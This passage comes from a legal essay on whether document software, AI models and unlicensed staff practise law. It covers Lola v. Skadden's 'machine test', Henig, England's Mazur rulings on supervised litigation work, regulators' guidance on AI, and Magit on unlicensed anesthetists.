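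The German account fits the small will program well. A book could print the six wills, each labeled, for example, "for married people with young children," and a reader who picked one would be answering the program's three questions. Adams made this argument about five printed forms and a program with the same five outcomes. It is hard to see why the program would be unlawful if the book is lawful.

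The comparison between software and a form book gets weaker as a program grows. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions allow more than a million documents, and no one can have read them all. The program's developers may have checked every clause without noticing that two of them conflict when a user gives a rare combination of answers. A reader of a form book at least gets a document that someone wrote as a whole.

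The American account better explains what the customer gets. Reynoso received papers for his own case and could not see which exemptions the program had passed over, or even that there was a choice. The program probably picked exemptions by the same rule for every customer, so the German reasoning might have protected it. That would be troubling, because a person cannot check a decision he does not know about. But Laughrey's comparison with a lawyer goes too far, because a lawyer who learns about the stepdaughter can change the question, which a fixed program cannot do.

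Neither account measures how much judgment the customer needs. Whether a child is under 18 is an ordinary fact, and the guardian clause that follows is easy to understand. Choosing exemptions requires comparing legal consequences, which most debtors could not do. A court that looked at whether customers could see and understand each choice would probably allow the first and restrict the second, even within one program. Adams preferred to let harmed users sue the company, which would avoid drawing this line but would help only people who discovered the mistake.

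### Replacing fixed rules with a language model

A language model can ask a question that nobody wrote in advance and draft a clause that isn't in any template. Lauritsen and Westermann studied how to combine such a model with a traditional document program. Their main example is a form for requesting a protection order against domestic violence in Washington State. The existing program handles names and checkboxes well but doesn't help people fill in the large empty box where they describe what happened. A model could interview them and help write the description.

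Lauritsen and Westermann tested the idea on three documents: a tenant's complaint to a landlord, a contract of sale and an employment contract. For each, they wrote five flawed drafts, usually missing some information. They gave the model the requirements, had it ask for whatever was missing, supplied the answers and told it to write a corrected version.

The questions covered all the missing information in 14 of the 15 cases. All five complaints and four of the five sale contracts met the requirements, but only one of the five employment contracts did, although that task left the least room for choice. The researchers had supplied a template with five blanks, one of which controlled whether to include a section on seminar days. The model got this condition wrong once. It also changed fixed wording, for instance by adding a date. A traditional program would have applied the condition correctly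 and left the fixed wording unchanged.

These error rates are for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and are a poor guide to those of late 2026 models, which are far stronger. A traditional program still copies a stored clause exactly, while a language model generates the text anew and may alter it unless other software locks the wording.

The model also went beyond its instructions in more useful ways. In one draft, the buyer of a bicycle had to collect it within two weeks, and the model generated a question about what would happen if he did not. The requirements had not mentioned this, but a careful lawyer might well have asked. A model could generate a similar question about the stepdaughter and catch a problem that the program's authors had missed. In another case, a tenant's draft said only that a leak had ruined a computer. The model added that the computer was essential to the tenant's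 personal and professional activities and that the damage had caused financial loss. The researchers did not count this as an invented fact, but a tenant who signed the document would be vouching for details he had never given.

The German court's reasoning depended on standardized clauses and answers selected by the user, so it does not cover a model with this freedom. Nobody decided in advance that every bicycle buyer should be asked about late collection. Laughrey's explanation does not fit either, because no employee wrote a rule for that case. Fletcher's phrase about personalized but automated counsel fits easily. Lauritsen and Westermann expect critics to attack such tools as unauthorized practice, or even as coaching a witness. They note that some traditional programs with extensive guidance already come close to the line between information and advice.

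A company could reduce the legal risk by using the model to interview the customer and fixed rules to select the clauses. The document would contain only wording that its authors had approved. But the choice of questions would still depend on the model, and choosing the right question is the hard part of the stepdaughter's case. Once someone has asked whether the man adopted her, a fixed rule can select the clause.

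## Document review and the machine test in Lola v. Skadden, 2015

David Lola was a licensed lawyer, but he argued that he had not been practicing law, a claim usually made by people accused of unauthorized practice. He wanted overtime pay, which federal law gives to clerical workers but not to practicing lawyers. A federal appeals court wrote that someone who only does tasks that a machine could do entirely is not practicing law. Commentators call this the machine test.

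### Overtime at $25 an hour

In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that the other side properly requests, called responsive documents, but may hold back privileged ones, such as confidential letters between a lawyer and a client. Sorting the documents is called document review, and law firms often hire temporary lawyers to do it.

Lola held a California law license but lived in North Carolina. For fifteen months from April 2012, he reviewed documents there for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. He earned $25 an hour and worked about 45 to 55 hours a week. According to his complaint, he looked for assigned search terms, sorted documents into preset categories and sometimes blacked out passages under a protocol. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) reports that software had already marked most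 of the documents before he saw them.

Federal law generally requires employers to pay time and a half for work beyond 40 hours a week, which would have given Lola roughly another $60 to $190 a week. Most professionals are exempt from this rule only if they are paid enough and their main duties require advanced knowledge or creative talent. Lawyers don't have to meet those conditions and are exempt if they hold a license and are "actually engaged in the practice" of law. Skadden therefore had a financial reason to define law practice broadly, at Lola's expense.

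### Does practicing law require judgment?

Judge Richard Sullivan, then a trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom LLP* (2014). He later wrote the 2025 appeals ruling against Upsolve. In *Lola*, he held that the federal overtime rule uses the definition of law practice in the state where the employee works, in this case North Carolina.

North Carolina's statute defines practicing law circularly, as performing "any legal service" for someone else, so Sullivan turned to a state bar ethics opinion about sending work to assistants abroad. The opinion groups document review with legal research and contract drafting as "legal support services," separate from clerical work. It allows assistants without an American license to do legal support work if a lawyer supervises them. Sullivan concluded that document review is law practice whoever does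 it, and that supervision merely makes it lawful for a nonlawyer to do.

Lola argued that practicing law requires legal judgment. Sullivan replied that junior lawyers spend much of their time checking quotations, citations and spelling, which takes little or no legal judgment. But clerical work doesn't become law practice because lawyers do it. If proofreading a brief counted as law practice, a freelance proofreader would need a lawyer's supervision. Sullivan's better argument was that the overtime rule exempts lawyers without requiring the close review of duties it requires for other professionals. He admitted that it seemed unfair to deny a lawyer overtime for a job that a supervised nonlawyer might also do.

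The Second Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 2015. Judge Pooler (2015), in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*, agreed that North Carolina law applied but rejected the view that all document review is law practice. Under the ethics opinion, foreign assistants may not exercise independent legal judgment in making decisions for a client. Pooler inferred from this that practicing law in North Carolina involves "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment."

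This is a strained reading of the ethics opinion. The opinion allows assistants to review documents but forbids them to exercise independent judgment, so it seems to treat document review as legal work even when it involves no such judgment. Pooler had better support in two North Carolina trial court decisions that relied partly on whether the work required legal judgment, and in similar decisions from Nevada, Colorado, Oregon, Illinois and New York. In a footnote, she wrote that the court might have asked North Carolina's courts to define the practice of law, but the state had no procedure for answering such questions.

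### How the machine test entered the opinion

Neither side had mentioned machines in its written arguments. Simon and colleagues trace the subject to Judge Raymond Lohier's questions at the hearing. Lohier told Skadden's lawyer, Brian Gershengorn, that a computer could check documents for search terms, and asked, "how in the world is that the practice of law?" Gershengorn answered that it would not be law practice if a computer were doing it, but that those were not the facts of the case. Above the Law's *Second Circuit Sympathetic To Contract Attorneys?* (2015) reports that he also argued the work was more complicated than Lola claimed.

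Pooler ended her opinion with this exchange. She wrote that the complaint, read in the way most favorable to Lola, described services that a machine could have provided. She added that both sides had agreed a person reviewing documents does not practice law by doing "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine."

Gershengorn's answer, at least as Simon and colleagues quote it, was narrower than Pooler's sentence. He conceded that a computer's own work is not law practice, while Pooler's sentence is about a person doing work that a computer could do. Someone who thinks that only people can practice law would accept the concession but could still reject Pooler's version, just as someone can believe that a calculator is not an accountant but that an accountant adding up a column of figures is still doing accounting.

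The machine test has little legal weight for several reasons:

- The court had to assume that Lola's complaint was true, because Skadden had asked for a dismissal before either side presented evidence. It decided only that the suit could continue, and no court found that his work was in fact mechanical.
- The test repeats a point on which the parties agreed, so the judges never heard an argument against it.
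- The court had already explained the result by the absence of legal judgment, so it did not need the test.
- A federal court was interpreting state law, and North Carolina's own courts are free to disagree.

Whether *Lola* counts as precedent is less clear. Lawyers often treat it as unpublished because it appears in the Federal Appendix, a series that printed appeals court decisions not selected for the main reports. But it is a signed opinion. The Second Circuit's unsigned summary orders, such as *Madanat v. First Data Corporation* (2015), carry a notice that they have no force as precedent, and *Lola* has no such notice. Even if *Lola* is precedent, the other limits remain.

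The parties settled soon after the case returned to the trial court. Skadden and the agency paid $75,000, which Lola shared with two other reviewers. Commentators estimated his share at a little over $7,500. After the first ruling, Lola had told a reporter that he could no longer get work as a contract lawyer.

### William Henig's 12,938 documents

William Henig, a New York lawyer, reviewed documents for the law firm Quinn Emanuel for two months in 2012 at a flat $35 an hour. He reviewed 12,938 documents in 297 hours, about one every 83 seconds. Like Lola, he sued for overtime. Both sides accepted that under New York law the case depended on whether he had exercised legal judgment. Judge Ronnie Abrams (2015) ruled against him in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP*, five months after the *Lola* appeal.

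In its training slides, the firm told reviewers to compare each document with the opposing side's requests and the client's objections to them, and warned that privilege involves "a lot of gray areas." Henig said that a lawyer at the firm had given him much simpler spoken instructions, which were to look for listed names and terms and to mark a document as privileged if it passed between a lawyer and a client with no outsider involved. Abrams assumed this was true but found from his own record that he had done more.

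| | Lola | Henig |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the ruling | His complaint, which the court had to assume was true | Training slides, emails, testimony and a record of his tags |
| Relevance | He looked for search terms and used preset categories | He used listed terms, which "almost certainly" decided whether a document was responsive |
| Privilege | The complaint mentions only blacking out passages under a protocol | He tagged 1,845 documents as privileged and questioned the status of three others in comments |
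| Room for choice | He alleged that he had none | He tagged one document as "key" because it seemed too important to bury |
| Later checks | The opinion does not describe any | Nobody else reviewed most of the 2,835 documents he marked as nonresponsive |

Some of this evidence is weaker than Abrams made it sound. The "key" document seemed to come from an angry senior executive, and anyone who has worked in an office could have spotted it. Henig marked no other document as key, and Abrams inferred from this that he had exercised legal judgment throughout the project. But Henig denied that anyone had told him to use that tag, so he may not have been looking for such documents.

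Lola's decisions were often final, but that also doesn't prove much about whether he used professional judgment. Finality makes a mistake more serious without making the decision harder, and a keyword search can also determine whether anyone ever reads a document.

Henig's work on privilege is better evidence. He marked one document as protected by the deliberative process privilege, which covers a government body's internal discussions before a decision. He said he had guessed from the name of the body that created the document, but even that guess required some idea of what the privilege covers. His comments on the three doubtful documents also weren't about whether a lawyer's name appeared, so he was not simply following the rule he described. Like a volunteer with Upsolve's script, he had clear instructions for ordinary cases and had to notice the unusual ones himself.

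Henig's lawyer conceded that the work took a little human judgment, and did not claim that a machine could have done it, but he argued that it took no legal judgment. The distinction is sensible, because recognizing an angry email takes human judgment but no legal training. Judge Abrams rejected the argument on the facts. If Lola's case had continued, Skadden could have searched his document tags for choices like Henig's, and Lola might have lost too.

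### Can a machine ever practice law?

Simon and colleagues call *Lola* a "watershed." They accept that it did not settle whether document review is law practice, but they think that under its reasoning any task could stop counting as law practice once a computer can do it. The profession's rules might then no longer cover that task. This would matter to investors as well as unlicensed providers, since the American Bar Association's model rules bar nonlawyers from owning a share of a law firm. Simon and colleagues expect this approach to bring more innovation but leave fewer protected jobs for lawyers.

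On this broad reading, a machine can never practice law, because any task it can do is not legal work. In 2015, Above the Law asked how a machine could then ever be liable for unauthorized practice. It quoted Kira Systems, whose software finds and analyzes contract clauses, as saying that the software could replicate "quite sophisticated legal judgment." If that was true, the broad reading would have exempted the software from unauthorized-practice rules because it could do legal work well.

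Horrigan (2015), in *The Lola Machine Test*, makes a similar objection with two imaginary projects. In the first, a lawyer marks every document that contains a keyword from an approved list. In the second, the reviewers study the case, discuss possible keywords in context and then judge each document by what they learned in training. Software could help with both, but the second project still seems to involve legal judgment, because a person weighing what a document means does the same thinking whether or not a computer could also do it. Horrigan had an interest in the subject because he worked for Relativity, which sold review software, but his argument does not depend on how well that software worked.

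The broad reading therefore has the odd result that a task can stop being legal work even though nothing about it has changed. It also conflicts with *Reynoso*, the 2007 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company had practiced law through software that chose a debtor's exemptions.

On the narrower reading, Pooler mentioned machines only to describe work without discretion. In 2015 most people would have understood "a machine could do it" to mean something like a keyword search. This reading fits the rest of her opinion, where she considers whether Lola exercised judgment and doesn't otherwise discuss what computers can do. It also allows courts to reach different results for the keyword project and the project that requires context. But courts must still decide how much judgment is enough, and for that reason one law blogger quoted by Simon and colleagues complained that *Lola* gives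 "surprisingly little help" with document review.

Calabresi (2021), in *Machine Lawyering and Artificial Attorneys*, asks when software itself exercises legal judgment. He thinks a decision tree, which sorts cases by fixed thresholds, doesn't exercise judgment because it only carries out steps someone chose in advance. A neural network may come close because it develops its own method of reaching a result, and even its developer may not know what that method is.

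But whether anyone can explain a program is a poor test of whether it does legal work. A better test would be what the program decides for the client. A neural network trained to find signatures on scanned contracts may be impossible to explain, but finding signatures is clerical. The program in *Reynoso* may have followed quite simple rules, but it made a choice that could have led a debtor to lose his car.

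Even if a machine cannot practice law, the company that sells it might, as in *Reynoso*. How far that reasoning extends to other software remains open. Colorado Lawyer (2024) says lawyers and judges must still consider whether AI-powered websites and apps can practice law. On the law firm Paul Weiss' podcast, *Containment and Counsel*, one lawyer says it is "really not obvious" that the statutes apply to a machine, "let alone the developer."

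### What machines can now do

Document review was already partly automated when Lola sued. In predictive coding, lawyers mark a sample of documents as responsive or not, and software learns from it to sort the rest. A federal court approved this method in 2012. Calabresi quotes the judge's remark that review by hand is "prone to human error and marred with inconsistencies."

By 2026, language models can do more of the reviewer's job. A firm can give a model written instructions like Quinn Emanuel's slides, and the model can read each document for its meaning, suggest a tag and explain the suggestion. It can flag an angry message from an executive without a list of angry words. Models also draft court filings. In a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, an insurer alleges that a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help produce 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to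 the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The insurer calls some of the arguments legally questionable.

Read literally, the machine test would now exclude from the practice of law much of the work that Abrams counted as law practice in *Henig*, and perhaps the drafting of routine motions. The practice of law would shrink each time AI models improved, so the test is also a poor way to choose which decisions people should keep making.

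Skadden's lawyers chose Lola's search terms and wrote his protocols, much as people now write a model's instructions and check samples of its results. If such preparation means that a machine does not do the task "entirely," then a machine could not have done Lola's task entirely either, and his work would fail the test that came from his case. If preparation does not count, a model that follows a lawyer's instructions through a million documents easily meets the test.

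Checking the results raises a similar problem. Lola's lawyer told the appeals court that his client's job was "simply oversight of a machine," and Lohier asked why such a routine job needed a person at all. Simon and colleagues infer from the exchange that a task done by a machine is still law practice if it needs a lawyer's oversight. But a court would have to decide which tasks need a lawyer, which is the question the machine test was meant to settle. Oversight also varies. Confirming that a document contains a search term takes a few seconds and no legal training, but checking whether a model has wrongly treated a letter as privileged may take more legal knowledge than Lola said he ever used.

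## Work done under a lawyer's supervision in Mazur, 2025 to 2026

The English case of *Mazur* concerned Peter Middleton, who had no license to conduct lawsuits but handled one under the supervision of a solicitor, the kind of lawyer who usually deals with clients and manages their cases. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that supervision did not entitle an unlicensed employee to conduct a lawsuit. Six months later the Court of Appeal ruled that such employees may do this work if the solicitor keeps responsibility for it.

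### What English law reserves

England and Wales reserve much less work for lawyers than American states do. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including appearing in court, preparing certain property and probate papers, and the "conduct of litigation." Legal advice is not on the list. Florida barred Marilyn Brumbaugh from telling her customers which divorce papers to use, but this Act would have allowed it.

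The conduct of litigation means starting a court case, pursuing or defending it, and taking related formal steps, such as serving documents on the other side. People may do this in their own cases, but they need authorization from a regulator or an exemption to do it for someone else. Doing it without either is contempt of court and a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The accused has a defense to the criminal charge if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that he was committing the offense.

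The reserved steps often take less judgment than the unreserved ones. In the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), nobody disputed that advising on a court case, gathering evidence and writing to the other side probably fall outside the conduct of litigation. An unlicensed consultant may therefore tell a landlord whether he has a good case but may not take charge of filing it. Florida did nearly the reverse with Brumbaugh. England may take this approach because filing a claim commits the client and takes up the court's time, so the court needs someone it can discipline.

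### The unpaid bill

Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay fees of more than £50,000 charged by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The firm hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, which filed a claim against them through the courts' online system. Middleton, an employee of Goldsmith Bowers, signed the details of the claim as "Head of Commercial Litigation." Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, discovered that he had no practising certificate, the license a solicitor needs. He had been suspended as a solicitor in 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates the profession, had later let Goldsmith Bowers employ him on the condition that someone supervised his work.

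In May 2024 a judge put the claim on hold and demanded an explanation. Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director at Goldsmith Bowers, replied that he had conduct of the case and that Middleton had been supporting him. Ashall said Middleton had given advice, taken the client's instructions, drafted and submitted the claim form, served documents and instructed a barrister. The two men spoke regularly about individual cases and met every month to discuss Middleton's work. Ashall added that other unauthorized staff at the firm filed claims, and that this was "the norm in commercial debt recovery."

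The SRA reviewed the matter in December 2024 and found nothing wrong, reasoning that the firm's authorization covered its employees. A second judge relied on the SRA's letter, let the claim proceed and awarded costs against Mazur and Stuart. They appealed to the High Court.

### Supporting a solicitor or conducting litigation

Mr. Justice Sheldon asked the SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, what an employee like Middleton was allowed to do. Both answered that he could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it himself, even under a solicitor's supervision. With this answer, the SRA abandoned the position it had taken in its letter. Sheldon accepted the distinction between supporting and conducting litigation on September 16, 2025, and canceled the costs order.

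Sheldon did not say whether Middleton had supported Ashall or conducted the litigation under Ashall's supervision. Middleton was not a party, and Sheldon thought a finding would be unfair to him and might interfere with a later investigation. That was reasonable, but it left law firms without an example to follow, and the distinction is hard to apply. When an employee drafts and submits a claim form, a solicitor can describe the work as support while an opponent describes it as conducting litigation under supervision.

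On appeal, the Law Society argued that an employee could prepare a claim form, but a solicitor had to approve it before it went to the court. Approval was required even if the deadline for suing was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the main judgment, called this line coherent but "remarkable," because it meant that many solicitors had organized their offices in a way that risked a crime whenever an employee filed a claim.

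The SRA then asked for an exception for simple debt cases. It argued that employees could file claims no solicitor had seen, provided they followed rigorous controls, such as detailed flow charts showing what to consider and when to ask for help. It said the professional judgment would remain with the solicitor. The Law Society adopted the exception.

This kind of flow chart divides the work much as Upsolve's script did, so the SRA is mostly right about where the judgment lies for routine debts. But the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), which brought the appeal, pointed out that if the exception let the employee file a claim that no solicitor knew about, prior approval could not be what made his work lawful. The explanation had to be that a solicitor remained responsible for it.

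### Managing clerks since 1883

Sheldon's ruling affected many people. CILEX regulates some 17,500 legal executives, specialist lawyers who are not solicitors, and most of them were not themselves authorized to conduct litigation. The 41 charities in the Law Centres Network, which give free legal help to poor people, sometimes had five caseworkers for every solicitor. They had to reorganize quickly, and the network's director feared that some would not survive. Birss wrote that these effects did not prove Sheldon wrong.

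He put more weight on history. In an 1883 case, solicitors had sent law stationers, who were not qualified, to the probate registry to hand in wills and collect the paperwork. The law reserved this work for solicitors and certain other professionals, but the House of Lords held that a solicitor did not have to do it personally. There was a "real solicitor" behind every application, and the stationers had acted in his name.

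Lord Blackburn, one of the judges in that case, added that a solicitor could not delegate work for which the client was relying on the solicitor's own skill and judgment. American courts draw a similar distinction between clerical work and professional judgment. Birss read the remark as limiting what a solicitor may properly delegate, which is a separate question from whether the person given the work commits an offense.

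By 1940 solicitors were delegating whole cases. In *Myers v. Elman*, a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time had left a lawsuit to Osborn, his experienced but unqualified managing clerk. When the other side asked the court to make the solicitor pay its costs personally, he argued that any misconduct was the clerk's. The House of Lords ordered him to pay anyway. Lord Atkin called delegation "inevitable" and said that the machinery of justice would not work without managing clerks, but he held that a solicitor could not escape his duty to the court by delegating. A 1946 article in the clerks' journal advised them to act, but cautiously, when something was urgent and the solicitor was unavailable.

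Birss inferred that Parliament knew about this practice when it passed the 2007 Act and would have said so if it had meant to end it. The best argument against him came from the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators. The Board argued that the Act expressly exempts supervised staff who work on property and probate papers but not those who conduct litigation, which suggests that Parliament omitted a litigation exemption on purpose. Birss answered that each reserved activity has its own history, so drawing conclusions about one from the drafting of another is unsafe.

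That is a weak answer to a serious point about the wording. The historical argument is more convincing. If the legislature had wanted to make managing clerks criminals, it would probably have said so, and Birss found no suggestion of such a change in the documents that led to the Act.

### What it means to "carry on" litigation

It is a crime to "carry on" a reserved activity without being entitled to. Birss read "conduct of litigation" as referring to the tasks, and "carrying on" as directing and controlling those tasks and taking responsibility for them. He disagreed with the Legal Services Board, which argued that "carry on" simply means "do." He cited an 1888 case in which the court held that a clerk who worked in a solicitor's office in the City of London did not "carry on business" there, because the business was the solicitor's.

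The Court of Appeal allowed CILEX's appeal on March 31, 2026, holding that an unauthorized person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of a solicitor or other authorized individual who retains responsibility for it. The authorized individual is then the one carrying on the litigation, and the unauthorized person commits no offense. The responsibility the solicitor must keep includes formal responsibility for each step, such as serving a document. It also includes the duties to act with integrity, maintain proper standards of work and serve the client's best interests, and the duty to the court to act with independence in the interests of justice.

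American authorities also tend to limit which tasks can be delegated. The North Carolina ethics opinion in Lola's case and the New York City Bar Association's 1995 statement on paralegals both reserve legal judgment for lawyers, even when a lawyer supervises the work. The SRA argued for a similar limit in the Court of Appeal, saying that the person exercising professional judgment in a lawsuit had to be authorized. Birss's rule has no such condition, so an experienced clerk can lawfully use a good deal of judgment in wording a claim if the case is really the solicitor's.

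English courts still ask whether work is clerical when no lawyer supervises it. In *Ndole* (2018), an unauthorized consulting company had served a claim form for a business that was representing itself. The Court of Appeal held that a self-represented party cannot delegate its right to conduct litigation. A postal worker who delivers the form performs a purely mechanical task and breaks no law, but the consultants had acted unlawfully by taking responsibility for serving it. The court called the distinction a question of "fact and degree." Birss confined that inquiry to helpers who have no authorized individual supervising them.

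English law thus has one test for an unlicensed provider and another for a lawyer's delegate. The test for delegates depends on who is in charge of the case, so courts do not have to measure how much judgment a form takes, which troubled American courts in the cases about deeds and tax returns. The test is also not circular, because a court can determine who is in charge from emails, meetings and instructions without first deciding which tasks belong to lawyers.

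However, responsibility alone would be too easy to satisfy. The solicitor in *Myers v. Elman* had to answer for a case he had largely left to his clerk. If courts always hold solicitors liable for their staff, every firm with a solicitor can say that he remains responsible. Courts therefore have to look at whether the solicitor directs and controls the work to tell real delegation from the lending of his name.

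### When the solicitor is not really in charge

Lady Justice Andrews addressed this danger in a short concurrence. She wrote that the question is whether the employee "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual." If not, the employee commits an offense. A solicitor's name on the letterhead would not be enough under this approach.

CILEX said at the hearing that a solicitor can still be responsible for the staff's work during a week's holiday, but not during a year's sabbatical. The court did not rule on either example. The solicitor in *Myers*, whose absences lasted several weeks, would fall between the two.

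Birss also gave more general guidance that some work requires a solicitor's approval before anything happens, while for routine work it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of his work. Birss thought that Ashall had plainly been carrying on the case against Mazur and Stuart, given his conversations and monthly meetings with Middleton. That conclusion rests largely on Ashall's own statement. The parties had already settled the claim for fees.

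The Court of Appeal soon had to clarify what its judgment in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026) meant for poorly supervised employees. Birss had originally written that employees could conduct litigation "provided" the solicitor put appropriate arrangements in place. Read literally, this meant that an employee might commit a crime because the solicitor had supervised them poorly. The Law Society questioned the wording, and the court revised it to make the arrangements "a matter of regulation." Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reported that the Law Society then changed its guidance, which had indicated that inadequate supervision could amount to the offense.

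The revision is fairer to employees, who seldom control how closely anyone supervises them. A careless supervisor now mainly risks professional discipline. But a solicitor who supervises badly enough no longer directs or controls the work, and the employee may then not really be acting on his behalf. The court did not say how poor the supervision must be for that to happen.

In its August briefing, *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the law firm RPC urged practices with many unqualified staff per solicitor to review their operating models as a priority so that they complied with the ruling.

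### The regulator's examples

Because the Court of Appeal left the details to regulators, the SRA (2026) published new guidance on June 12. It is 24 pages long, up from 9 in the previous version, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under the guidance, a solicitor can direct a case by giving instructions for it or by setting up a standard process in which staff refer anything unusual to a supervisor. The amount of checking should depend on the risk to the client, how much judgment the work requires and the experience of the person doing it.

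The SRA's *Effective supervision*, as the guidance is titled, illustrates this with fictional firms:

| Work | How the firm supervises it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small injury claims | One solicitor writes all the standard documents, holds weekly meetings with three legal executives who manage five paralegals, and runs audits | An example of suitable controls |
| High-volume legal services | A solicitor with his own cases looks at the work of 10 paralegals every few months | Not effective |
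| High-risk work, including legal aid | Supervisors check a small sample because there are too many files | Not effective |
| Advice on new leases | Six paralegals use a template, and the partner checks nothing unless they ask | £15,000 fine |
| Consumer claims | Twelve paralegals follow a process map under a part-time supervisor whose experience is in criminal law | £30,000 fine |

In the lease example, the property developer changed its standard terms, but the paralegals kept sending out advice based on the old ones. They did not know they were supposed to read the leases as well as the template, and nobody noticed for more than five years. A rule that staff must report unusual cases would not have helped, because every case looked ordinary to them. The SRA advises supervisors to include work the employee has not asked about in the sample they review. This is a better safeguard because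 it can expose a mistake the employee cannot see.

At the injury firm, paralegals may write to medical experts and summarize their reports, but the solicitor decides whether a report is adequate and whether it helps or hurts the claim. He chose this division after considering his staff's skills, so another firm might reasonably choose a different one.

In another example, a solicitor with three years' experience supervises an unauthorized colleague with twenty. The SRA thinks this can work with suitable controls, though the solicitor has to consider whether he is capable of supervising the colleague. He is responsible for the work, even though he may be less likely than his colleague to spot a mistake in it.

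The SRA's explanation of when it may take action also refers to the exercise of judgment. Its warning signs include an unauthorized person making substantive decisions about a case, determining its strategy or dealing with the court as if responsible for it. Birss had allowed employees to perform "any tasks," so a substantive decision cannot be unlawful merely because an employee made it. The signs are better treated as evidence of whether the solicitor is directing the case. If a clerk settles every question of strategy and the solicitor learns about it afterward, the solicitor is probably not directing the case.

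### Software as the delegate

The SRA's guidance covers AI in two short paragraphs. Firms must subject AI output to "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement," and an authorized individual must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service delivered with AI. In August the regulator issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), reminding solicitors that AI "has no separate legal personality" and that they are responsible for their work however they prepare it. Supervisors may also breach their duties if a junior colleague submits invented citations to a court without adequate review. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal.

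The retained-responsibility test applies easily to AI, perhaps too easily. A clerk can gradually take over a case from a solicitor, so a court may have to work out which of them was in charge. Because software cannot take responsibility from a solicitor, he remains responsible for what his AI system files even if he never looks at it, so the test can restrain him only through its requirement of direction and control.

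The criminal law would also have less effect on work done by AI. An employee who runs a case on his own commits an offense, but software cannot, and the solicitor who fails to supervise it is authorized to conduct litigation. If he let an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps toward a goal) run a debt case with no supervision, he would probably face professional discipline, a costs order or a negligence claim. The Court of Appeal did not discuss AI, so this is an inference from its reasoning about people.

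Neither SRA document says whether a solicitor may check only a sample of an AI system's routine work. A system that files simple debt claims under a solicitor's rules is much like the employee with the flow chart, whose claims no solicitor has to see first. But sampling an employee's work makes sense partly because of the employee's record, and the SRA says a trainee needs more checking than someone who has done similar work well for years. An AI system can build up a record too, but its supplier may replace the underlying model, and the old record is then weak evidence of how the new model will perform. The firm would need to return to closer checking after each change, as the partner in the lease example should have done when the developer changed its terms.

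American guidance also treats AI as something a lawyer supervises. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, covers nonlawyers, outside vendors and automated systems in one guideline on supervision. Separate guidelines cover AI agents and other "systems authorized to act," and unauthorized practice and AI systems that face the public. This separates a lawyer's delegates from unlicensed providers, as the English courts do. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2026) also covers AI agents, at the request of the state's supreme court. The law firm Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) summarizes the California position as allowing AI to assist lawyers but not to displace their ethical duties, including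 supervision. That is closer to Birss than to Sheldon, because lawyers can delegate tasks as long as they keep the duties.

For court papers, the rules on AI are stricter than the English rules on clerks. Under a New York court rule that took effect on June 1, 2026, attorneys may prepare papers with AI without disclosing it, but they must "carefully review the paper" (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). English judges have also told lawyers to verify everything in their legal submissions, whatever tools they used. Yet a solicitor may let a trusted clerk file a routine debt claim without reading it. The stricter rule makes sense for legal arguments, where an invented case can mislead a judge. It is harder to justify for a form that contains only names, dates and a sum of money, if the firm has good evidence that its system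 fills in such forms at least as accurately as the clerk.

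## Doctors, therapists and their assistants, from Magit (1961) to the AI laws of 2025 and 2026

In English litigation, an employee without a license may do any task for a solicitor who stays responsible for it. California's highest court took the opposite approach to medicine in 1961, when it ruled that only a statute, not a doctor's supervision, could make an unlicensed person's medical work lawful. Since 2025, several state legislatures have passed laws on what therapists and insurers may leave to AI.

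### Three anesthetists in Beverly Hills

Jack Magit was the chief anesthesiologist of the Doctors Hospital in Beverly Hills. He employed three men with medical degrees from Mexico, Italy and Turkey who had trained as anesthesiologists in the United States but had no medical license in any state. With his permission, they gave patients anesthetics during operations, including injections into the spine. California's Board of Medical Examiners revoked Magit's license for helping them practice medicine illegally.

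A trial court sided with Magit. It found that the three men were highly competent and that, as far as Magit knew, a licensed physician had always supervised them. The hospital's lawyer had also told him the arrangement was legal. In *Magit v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1961), Chief Justice Gibson of the Supreme Court of California still held that Magit had broken the law.

Gibson first had to decide whether giving an anesthetic was medical treatment, since no statute expressly reserved it for doctors. He thought it was plainly part of the surgery it made possible. It also involved using drugs and piercing tissue, which the state's code listed among the things a medical license allows. If it were not treatment, he pointed out, anyone could do it, because no other law prohibited it.

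Neither supervision nor the men's skill was a defense for Magit. Gibson wrote that California, to protect the public, required competence to be "determined by the state and evidenced by a license." He cited an earlier case in which an osteopath's license was suspended for 30 days for telling a chiropractor to stitch a patient under his supervision.

A lawyer can read a paralegal's petition before filing it, but an anesthetist's mistake may injure the patient before the surgeon notices. That is a practical reason to trust supervision less in an operating room than in a law office. Gibson relied on the licensing statute instead, so his rule would apply equally to a medical task that a doctor could easily check.

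He did think the board had punished Magit far too severely. The law had been unclear and Magit had acted in good faith, so the court sent the case back for a lighter penalty and suggested probation.

### Exceptions for nurses and interns

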